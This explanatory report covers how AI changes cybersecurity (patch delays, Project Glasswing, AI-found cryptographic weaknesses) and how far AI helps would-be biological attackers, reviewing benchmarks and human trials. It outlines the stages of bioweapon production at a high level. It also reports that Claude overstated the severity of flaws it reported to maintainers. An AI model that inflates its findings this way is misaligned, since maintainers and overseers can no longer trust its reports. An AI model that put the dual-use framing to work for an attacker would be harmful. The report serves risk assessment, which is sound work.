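An attacker who knows about a flaw can use it until the target installs the patch. Releasing the patch can temporarily increase the risk, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the maintainers repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation takes 90 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit. The organisation is then exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 89 days. This effect is the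 main reason to worry about installation delays.

AI has sped up discovery the most. Older automated tools feed a program huge numbers of inputs and wait for it to crash. A language model can also reason about the code. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

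The later stages still depend on people. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, and maintainers have to check that a patch doesn't break anything else. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but most of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so the true average may be longer. Installation is harder to speed up. A hospital, for example, has to test an update against its other software and choose a safe time to restart its machines. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

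Rushing to patch flaws can itself cause outages. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Waiting to test a patch before installing it may therefore be reasonable, at least while attackers are slow to exploit flaws.

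### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to selected defenders instead, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It widened the programme in June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). In October it moved members into a new scheme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

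By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can check little of this, because companies often repair their own products quietly.

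The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and Anthropic's update. The November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
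| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, only a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check.

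VulnCheck, a security firm that sells vulnerability data, considers the results poor. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

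VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers has more support. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, it rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

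VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the company overstated the danger. The number is hard to interpret because a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. If he is right, withholding the model gave defenders less of a lead than Anthropic thought.

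### What AI found in cryptography

In 2026, AI models found both programming mistakes in encryption software and weaknesses in the underlying algorithms. A programming mistake affects only the software that contains it and can be patched, whereas a weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it and may require replacing the algorithm everywhere.

The first important mathematical result was a better attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, one designed to withstand future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. HAWK's security depends on a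 lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in this lattice that nobody had exploited.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

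Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack of its kind. It still requires the attacker to obtain encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, far more than is feasible. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

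On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets larger. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the algorithm does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve.

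Days later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people were confusing these discoveries with the earlier ones.

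| Finding | What it weakens | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July 2026 | A signature scheme that nobody had deployed | Other candidate signature schemes and lattice cryptography in general |
| AES, July 2026 | A version with 7 of the 10 rounds | The full cipher |
| Lattice papers, November 2026 | Certain structured-lattice problems, for an attacker with a quantum computer | The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
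| Joint statement, December 2026 | Some cryptography now in use, which the companies have not named | The US post-quantum standards |

The US government had learned of the December discoveries first. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two families of algorithms that secure most internet connections (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). According to Bloomingbit, however, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used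 in online finance.

These statements are compatible, because a discovery can reduce an algorithm's safety margin without making an attack practical. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended moving quickly. Outsiders can't judge how much safety margin is left, and Soghoian understands that the people who know have sworn to keep it secret.

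Organisations have reason to switch encryption algorithms quickly even if no practical attack exists yet. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and switching next year won't protect what they recorded this year. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) argued in July that AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, since the world was already changing algorithms and could test the replacements before relying on them. This argument holds only if the replacements survive, so organisations also benefit from systems that let them swap algorithms easily. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this ability the real measure of readiness.

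### The case for defenders

Defenders can get the strongest models first because developers choose who receives them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic's approach by initially limiting the most powerful cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

A company also has the source code of its own products and can scan new code before release, so some flaws never reach customers. An attacker usually has to work from the finished program. Open-source software doesn't give defenders this advantage, because attackers can read the code too.

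AI can also help fix flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks this went faster than its open-source work mainly because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

The most lasting gain could come from formal proofs. A proof can rule out a type of failure for every input within stated limits, while an ordinary test checks only some inputs. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A proof covers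 only the stated property, so a library proven not to crash from memory errors may still let in an unauthorized user.

### The case for attackers

Defenders have to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. A hospital that patches 99 percent of its 1,000 machines still leaves 10 exposed. Good monitoring reduces the attacker's advantage, but many organisations don't have it.

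Some old machines run software whose maker no longer issues patches, and some control physical processes that the operator can't easily stop for an update. In August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, but the intelligence agencies of five allied countries had given the same timescale in June, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

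Project Glasswing began with the makers of important software, and a small water company benefits from their work only when it installs the patches. Some help is also going directly to those who defend such operators. Anthropic has chosen 11 firms for a programme on industrial systems, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026).

Attackers can also tolerate more failures than defenders can, because an exploit that fails on half of its targets may still be profitable, while a patch that breaks software for one customer in a hundred is a serious problem.

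### What would tip the balance

A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers catch up. With Mythos Preview, they had less than five months before anyone could download its rival GLM-5.3. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or about 100 a month. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At the same rate, patching them all would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without saying so, but even a quarter of it would take longer to clear than the head start lasted. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that a well-staffed company can patch flaws much faster.

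The balance also depends on how many flaws are left to find. If two independent searches of the same program turn up mostly the same flaws, few probably remain. The usual estimate is:

total flaws ≈ (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each search finds 100 flaws. If 50 of them turn up in both searches, the estimated total is 200, and the two searches have together found 150. If only 5 turn up in both, the estimate is 2,000, which leaves more than 1,800 for an attacker to find. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI models probably tend to find the same easy ones, which would make the estimate too low.

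Different teams have found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap suggests that fewer flaws remain to be found, but it also means that an attacker could find the same flaw while a maintainer is still working through a queue of reports.

Anthropic expects a dangerous interim period followed by much safer software. That seems plausible for browsers, cloud services and phones, whose makers can find flaws early and install patches on users' behalf. Attackers' advantage may last months against these products, but it could last years where patching depends on an overworked administrator or on replacing equipment. More staff to check reports, automatic updates that operators can safely reverse, and shared security services for small organisations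 would shorten that period more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

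## The steps to a biological weapon and where AI could help

Making a biological weapon takes physical work, unlike a cyberattack, so a model can help with some steps far more than with others. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o* system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) divides the process into five steps: ideation (choosing a pathogen or toxin), acquisition (obtaining it), magnification (producing enough of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release.

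### Why every step has to succeed

An attempt fails if any one of the five steps fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has a 50 percent chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all five is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3 percent

If each of five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90 percent, the total is still under 6 percent, and even guaranteed success at that step would only double the original figure. Modest help with every step would do more, since raising all five from 50 to 60 percent gives a total of nearly 8 percent.

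The calculation allows only one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance of success at each step rises to 75 percent and the overall chance to 24 percent. But a second try helps little if the person repeats the same mistake. Advice on what went wrong may therefore be more useful than the original instructions, which is one reason many biology tests focus on troubleshooting.

Sceptics emphasise that some steps require more than information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one part of the chain of steps to a weapon, and that nobody had shown how it affects the risk across the whole chain. It also concluded that the language models of the time added little to what an attacker could find on the internet. Models have since improved too much for that conclusion to apply to current ones, but the point about the chain doesn't depend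 on how good the models are.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacle. It argues that automation, outsourcing and amateur laboratories may make both easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around the obstacles. This is a good reason to keep testing what models know, but it doesn't show that the physical obstacles have gone.

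### Tacit knowledge

Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner with the same recipe may fail several times. Laboratory work also relies on tacit knowledge, and two historical programmes are the usual evidence that it matters for weapons.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a trained virologist. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The bacteria that members released from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult's failure with biological weapons is mixed evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because good advice might have prevented some of its mistakes.

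The Soviet programme took years to move production from one site to another, even though experienced scientists moved along with the written instructions. This delay is evidence that documents aren't enough. The programme's staff of tens of thousands is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union wanted many weapons on a military scale and a smaller attack would need fewer people.

Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette, and he expected AI to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that scientists could describe but seldom write down. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. He thought AI assistants could make weak and communal knowledge less of a barrier.

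Some researchers think tacit knowledge is already less of a barrier than the historical cases suggest. Commercial kits now replace work that scientists once did by hand, and published protocols and videos show techniques that students used to learn only from a supervisor. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) argues that language models may be materially lowering the barrier too, because novices with a model often reached expert level on computer-based tasks. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers partial support from outside biology. In its method, a model analyses experts' decisions and turns the patterns into written steps for novices, so the experts don't have to explain themselves. This method could capture experts' unwritten judgement, but not their manual skill.

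Robots might replace some of the manual skill. A set of tasks that SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built to test AI models includes writing code for a liquid-handling robot. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than the median human expert on the set as a whole. Someone would still need access to such a robot, which does only part of the work.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an attempt to test tacit knowledge directly with unpublished multiple-choice questions, which were written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and cover all five steps. A person could learn some of the answers only by knowing people in the field, and others only by trying the procedure. Every model tested scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus. These scores are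 evidence about Sandbrink's weak and communal kinds of tacit knowledge, but not about somatic knowledge, which written questions can't test.

### Tests of biological knowledge

The best-known public test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by people involved in the work, explains how they made it. They worked with 57 virologists to develop 322 multiple-choice questions, many based on practical problems from the virologists' own experiments. Many questions include images, and they tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The test covers methods that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

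Virologists then answered questions in their own specialties that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists, while GPT-4o, released about a year earlier, had outscored 53 percent. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions had risen more than fourfold since November 2022.

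The experts averaged only 22 percent, partly because the scoring is strict. In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Suppose each question has six statements and a person judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time. If the judgements are independent, that person gets 0.8^6, or 26 percent, of the questions right. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time gets 53 percent right. A model with twice an expert's score may therefore be only moderately more accurate on each statement.

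SecureBio has since built three similar tests. One covers pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse, another covers routine molecular biology, and the third, World-Class Biology, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The OpenAI scores in the table come from SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The open-weight scores come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam.

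| Test | Expert reference score | OpenAI model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 56% (GLM-5.2, text-only questions) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 65% (GPT-5.5) | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 48% (Kimi K3) |

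The open-weight models took a text-only part of a newer version of the VCT, so GLM-5.2's apparent lead there means little.

The VCT can no longer show whether a leading model has reached expert level, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert who took it. It also ranks the leading models unreliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 58 percent for that model, 59 percent for Mythos 5 and 55 percent for Opus 5. On an older version of Anthropic's testing set-up, Opus 5 had scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 had scored 56 percent, so a technical change reversed their order.

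The pathogen test has the same problem among open-weight models, where the top five score within one percentage point of each other. It has only 100 questions, so a score of 60 percent has a sampling error of about 10 points either way. World-Class Biology still distinguishes between models, with a 20-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the best open-weight model.

Refusals complicate the comparison because a test that counts them as wrong answers measures a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the pathogen questions. A low score may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model could help someone who had removed its safeguards.

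A harder quiz would separate the models again, but it would still measure knowledge. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that their organisation has been shifting its focus from whether a model knows biology to whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Measuring this requires laboratory trials with people and tests in which models carry out tasks.

### Who might try, and what limits them

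The same model would help different attackers at different steps. The table gives a rough division, and real cases can fall between the rows.

| Attacker | Main limits | Where AI could help most |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Nearly every step, especially laboratory work | Explanation and troubleshooting |
| Trained scientist | Work outside their own specialty | Filling gaps in neighbouring fields |
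| Organised group | Recruiting specialists and keeping them secret | Standing in for a missing specialist |
| State | Fear of retaliation and, for new weapons, scarce expertise | Faster research |

A trained scientist may already have the skills and access needed to make a biological weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. He died before any trial. AI would have been little help to someone in his position, but it might help a scientist from another field a lot.

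Groups and states can hire people, so AI helps them differently from lone attackers. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others, partly because of AI and partly because of cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) holds that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't block a state, which others have to deter instead.

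Anthropic's thresholds follow a similar division. CB-1, much like the older ASL-3 standard, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found that the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic was less sure about the earlier Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards.

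### Help to novices or to experts

People who worry most about novices point to how many of them there are. Their argument is sound, because even if very few people want to cause mass death, most of those who do are not biologists. But AI Frontiers goes too far when it contrasts a few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who can use a chatbot, and concludes that public models raise the risk by "orders of magnitude". A chatbot user with a virologist's answers still lacks a virologist's practical skills and laboratory.

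The opposing argument is that experts are far more likely to succeed and will benefit from AI sooner, since they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's testers found some evidence for this. Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

An invented example shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. Suppose there are 100 million novices and 100,000 experts, and one in a million of each group would make an attempt. That gives an average of 100 attempts by novices and 0.1 by experts. Suppose also that AI adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance of success at each of the five steps.

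| Attackers | Expected attempts | Chance at each step | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 100 | 10% | 0.001 |
| Experts without AI | 0.1 | 50% | 0.003 |
| Novices with AI | 100 | 20% | 0.032 |
| Experts with AI | 0.1 | 60% | 0.008 |

AI shifts the larger danger from experts to novices. But if AI can't help with one hands-on step, and a novice has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it, the expected number of successes among novices with AI falls to 0.00016, about a fiftieth of the figure for experts. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, which written tests can't establish.

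Scientists working outside their specialty may gain more than either group. In an exercise that Anthropic commissioned, five biologists each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Because there were only five teams and all of them used AI, the exercise can't show how much the model contributed.

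Safeguards may also reduce AI's help to novices more than its help to experts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss risky topics in general terms and withhold practical detail. It thought this would probably limit how much the model helps novices, while experienced people could still use it to find the bottlenecks in a project. Open-weight models offer less protection. According to Reflection AI, ten of the 13 models it tested refused at most 36 percent of the high-risk biology requests that SecureBio recommends refusing.

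Developers have begun to shift their attention from novices to experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or accelerate experts, because the company already assumes that the model can help people with basic training. A developer that waited for proof that models help novices might miss years in which they had been helping trained people. But misuse by experts is harder to prevent. Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards for vetted life scientists, who need the help for legitimate research, and a malicious scientist at a real laboratory is more likely than a novice to pass the vetting.

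## Trials and recorded cases of AI help in biology

Written tests can't show whether AI helps people in a laboratory, so researchers have also run trials with human participants. The largest so far have tested novices. The cases of possible misuse that Anthropic has published involve working scientists, so the trials reveal little about how much AI helped those scientists.

### Planning studies from 2024

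Early trials tested planning on paper. In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people work in small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model produced slightly less workable plans and teams with the other produced slightly more workable ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models refused some requests, which may have hidden part of what they could do.

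OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant either, though the biologists' larger gain could mean that GPT-4 helps people with more training more.

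Both studies soon went out of date. By spring 2025, newer models outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that in Anthropic's trials that year, AI help notably improved participants' planning for how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Some of these early studies had only 8 to 10 participants, and producing a plausible plan is much easier than getting an experiment to work.

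### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested the same question in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology, so refusals should have mattered less than in RAND's study.

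The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, which prevented them from picking a more striking one later. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. In the laboratory, they received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed.

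The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together they model the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was to measure RNA. The table combines the main result with the figures Active Site published for individual tasks.

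| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

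The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without, a significant difference. That comparison deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several the researchers made.

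AI users also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split the work after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is mainly a reason to run another trial.

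Even a participant who completed every task would have been far from producing a weapon. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified the DNA task. Participants also never had to combine the steps into one project.

### What the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site's trial had less power than its designers intended because they had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. A trial with about 75 people per group would detect a difference that large 90 percent of the time.

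If AI really raises novices' success rate from 6.6 to 15 percent, a group of 77 using it would have 11 or 12 successes on average. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, the trial had only about a 41 percent chance of detecting such a rise. An 80 percent chance would have required about 190 people in each group.

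Hong and colleagues estimate slightly higher power, 36 percent if AI doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73 percent if it triples them. A rise from 6.6 to 15 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so by their figures, too, the trial's chance of detecting it was close to even.

The trial was much better at detecting a very large effect, with about a 95 percent chance of finding a difference if AI had raised the success rate to 27 percent. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virus builders within eight weeks. It is poor evidence that the models had no effect, because two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

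Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results came out, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30 percent for the internet group and 40 percent for the AI group, perhaps because people who do such work every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

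The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small revision seems right because the trial ruled out a large effect but not a moderate one. If a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, they would raise their estimate to 0.7 percent.

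### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Some people had taken the result as proof that a lack of practical skill was holding novices back.

They looked at the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, a choice that requires only a computer. Of the 77 AI users, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have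 succeeded, 12 did.

The success rate at the laboratory stage was therefore up to 41 percent, not the 21 percent that the original count implied. If all 60 people had started with the right choices and succeeded at the higher rate, about 32 percent of the AI group would have completed the task, instead of 16 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

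This matters for newer models because advice is easier to improve than manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Success at the DNA task would still not be enough, because most people in both groups also failed to produce the virus.

More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. This result also challenges the common view of which skills beginners lack. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows movements that text can only describe.

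### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had suggested that AI helps beginners. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure that took about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five AI users succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI.

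With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference between the groups. The researchers treat the experiment as a pilot and do not claim to have measured uplift.

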